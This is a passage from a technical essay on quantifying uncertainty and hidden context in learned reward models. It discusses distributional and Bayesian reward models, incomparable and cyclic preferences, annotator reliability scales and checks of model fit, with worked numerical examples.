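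That width is variation between contexts, not epistemic uncertainty. More answers would make the estimate of the standard deviation of 10 more precise, but not make the standard deviation smaller, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their method is not meant to measure uncertainty from limited data. Conversely, the network may extrapolate a narrow distribution for a response unlike anything in the training data, even though nobody's opinion of that response is known. An engineer could train an ensemble of distributional models to measure both variation between contexts and epistemic uncertainty. The average spread within each model would estimate the variation, and disagreement between the models would give some indication of the uncertainty that more data could reduce.

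The spread doesn't show what caused it either. Pooled answers look the same whether 40% of people disagree with the rest or everyone errs 40% of the time. To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the share of the variance in utility that comes from differences between options. The Gaussian version gave 0.89 for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, which reflects the mixing of objectives, but the two values for the helpful half differ so much that a single r² is hard to interpret.

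Ranking responses by the 1% quantile lowered the jailbreak rate to 20.3% or 13.4% and reduced accuracy on helpfulness by at most two points. This rule penalises any response that is rated badly in some context, which suits harmful requests. It would not help the students in the college example. If information about Pell Grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of customers and raises it by 20 for the rest, it is worth 3.2 on average, but its 1% quantile is −1.

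### Options that a person cannot compare

One person can also have conflicting utility functions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person who keeps every option that is best on at least one of her utility functions. In their example, one option has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and another has 9.10 and 8.88. Each is better on one function, so she keeps both. Annotators who compare language-model responses usually have to pick one. If the responses are incomparable to an annotator, she may choose at random and sometimes reverse her choice, and a model with one utility function fits those reversals as noise.

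Suppose a customer is repeatedly asked to choose between a large flat in the suburbs and a small one in the centre, and she chooses each half of the time. After 1,000 answers, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference in utility is zero, with an interval of ±0.12. This implies that the flats are equally good to her, but she may instead be unable to compare them. Now suppose one flat is offered at a discount that would raise the utility of either flat by 1. If the flats were equally good to her before, she should choose the discounted one 73% of the time. If she can't compare them, she may still choose evenly. About 100 answers with the discount would usually be enough to tell these cases apart.

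A model with two utility functions can represent the difference if people are allowed to keep both options. Benavoli and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to 100 simulated choices of this kind and recovered both functions, except for differences that don't affect the choices.

Mistaking incomparability for noise matters when an AI system decides whether to consult someone. Benavoli and colleagues analyse an assistant that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person. They show that deferring is never optimal if the assistant is certain of the person's utility function and regards her choices as noisy. When A's utility is 0.41 higher than B's, acting on A gains the full 0.41, but deferring gains it only 60% of the time, or 0.25 on average. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant with a single best-fit utility function never deferred, while assistants with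 approximate posteriors sometimes did. As a posterior narrows around the wrong model, the uncertainty that gave the assistant a reason to defer disappears.

### Choices that depend on the alternative

Interactions between attributes can be mistaken for a failure of the utility model. *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra, 2026) studies surveys in which respondents choose between two hypothetical political candidates with randomly assigned attributes. In one example, being an outsider adds 5 points to a candidate's support and being a moderate adds 3, but being both subtracts 6. A moderate outsider therefore gains 2 points, fewer than a hardline outsider. Because both attributes belong to the same candidate, their interaction is part of that candidate's utility, and the choice still depends on the difference between the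 two candidates' utilities. A network with hidden layers can learn such interactions without a change to the choice model.

The model fails when an option's appeal depends on what it is compared with. Suppose each extra room costs slightly more, and a renter ignores a difference of one room but cares a great deal about a difference of two. She prefers one room to two and two rooms to three, but three rooms to one. She always gives the same answers, but no utility function fits them because they form a cycle. Each flat wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same utility and predicts even odds for every pair. After 10,000 answers about each pair, the 95% intervals for the utility differences are only ±0.03.

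A network that takes both flats together as input could learn her choices, but a search for the best flat would then have no utility to maximise.

### Intervals for annotators of different reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single reward function but let annotators differ in how consistently they follow it:

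P(a chosen over b) = σ(s(x)·(r(a) − r(b)))

The scale s depends on annotator characteristics x, such as age and education. Estimating s along with the reward r generally widens the 95% intervals for r. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, these intervals contained the true reward between 91.7% and 95.3% of the time. The simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly, so the results support the interval formula but not the model of the annotators.

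Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. People who were somewhat familiar with language models and people aged 55 to 64 had a higher scale than the baseline group. Liu and colleagues interpret the scale as rationality and describe annotators with a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial. The 40% who prefer B could get that label merely for having different tastes.

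Which group gets the label can depend on how the analyst codes the data. Reversing the signs of both s and r leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the analyst must fix part of s in advance. Suppose members of both groups follow their own preference 90% of the time, and each of 1,000 people answers once. If the analyst sets s to 1 for the larger group, the interval for r(A) − r(B) is 1.93 to 2.46 and the smaller group has a scale of about −1. If the analyst instead sets s to 1 for the smaller group, the interval is −2.52 to −1.87, and the model fits the answers equally well.

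The model can therefore show that groups answer differently, as long as x describes what separates them. But a single reward multiplied by a scale can only produce a ranking, its exact reverse, or indifference. It can't produce both groups' rankings when one ranks three options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a.

Liu and colleagues' intervals for the difference between two responses' rewards ignore the correlation between those rewards, as does the overlap test in *RewardUQ*. They add the two variances on the grounds that the responses come from different language models, but both rewards use the same estimated weights. In one comparison, rewards of 0.494 and 0.472 led to an interval of −1.138 to 1.183, which may be much too wide.

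### A posterior for each person

A few of a person's other choices can show which group she belongs to. Suppose people who prefer A choose the shorter of two summaries 80% of the time, and people who prefer B do so 20% of the time. Before seeing any choices, we would give a new annotator a 40% chance of preferring B. If she chooses the longer summary once, that probability rises to 73%, and after three times in a row, to 98%.

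*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model trained to make this kind of inference without being retrained for each person. The model reads N example choices along with a new pair and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one response is preferred. The distribution has parameters μ·τ and (1 − μ)·τ, where μ is its mean, given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and a larger τ makes it narrower. The training objective favours distributions that make the actual choice probable and penalises their divergence from a uniform distribution, with a weight of λ/N.

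This loss largely determines the interval's width. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single training choice, the loss is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ. With their preferred λ of 0.1, eight examples give a τ of 82, the value an exact posterior would have after 80 direct answers about the new pair. The optimal τ is the same when people disagree about the pair. If a share p prefers the first response, the average loss is lowest for a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + p·N/λ and 1 + (1 − p)·N/λ, which add up to 2 + N/λ. A trained network may not reach this optimum, but the loss does not reward a wider interval when the examples conflict or have little to do with the new pair.

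The model's predictions adapted to the examples. On two benchmarks for safety and helpfulness, accuracy was as high as 89% when the examples and the test labels both favoured more harmful or dishonest responses. In another test, Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and measured the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. The average gap between the two shares fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64.

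The gap they call a calibration error is not evidence that the Beta intervals are right. If 30% of one person's examples are mistakes, the best guess for each new pair is still her usual preference, so a good model should predict the mistaken choice for almost none of the pairs, not for 30% of them. The examples also came from datasets with reversed or mixed labels, not from individual people. The crowd-sourced robot labels, which none of the five posteriors predicted well, would be a harder test if the dataset records who gave each answer.

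### What checks of fit can reveal

The most direct check is to compare predicted and actual choices for each pair. In the three-option example, the chooser would pick a over b in about 600 of 1,000 new answers. The standard model predicts 424, with a standard deviation of 16, so the failure would be obvious.

Coarser checks can miss this misfit. Comparing each option's predicted and observed total wins doesn't detect it, because the fitted model reproduces those totals. A calibration plot that puts the predictions of 0.78 and 0.82 in the same bin also shows no error, because one is 0.18 too high and the other is 0.18 too low.

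Asking people the same question twice reveals some errors that the first check misses. If everyone were a noisy chooser with a utility difference of 0.41, 52% of people would repeat their answer, but in the original example everyone does. The table shows the results of both checks for the cases above and for a mistake that everyone makes.

| Case | Choices for each pair | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
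| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | Fit exactly | Reveal the error |
| Two groups rank three options differently | Reveal the error | Reveal the error |
| One person chooses at random between incomparable options | Fit exactly | Fit exactly |
| One person has cyclic preferences | Reveal the error | Reveal the error |
| Everyone overrates long responses | Can fit exactly | Can fit exactly |

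The discount test can reveal the error when options are incomparable. If people share a mistake, such as favoring long responses, more questions of the same kind won't reveal it, because a utility function that rewards length predicts their answers correctly. Detecting the mistake would require outside evidence, such as fact-checking the long responses.

Even a model with a separate, correct ranking for each person can't show which response is better on average. If 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 1 unit, A is better by 0.2 on average. If the 40% prefer B by 3 units instead, B is better by 0.6. People who always choose the response they prefer give the same answers in both cases, so the posterior is the same. Choices between lotteries would show how strong each preference is relative to the same person's other preferences, but not relative to anyone else's.
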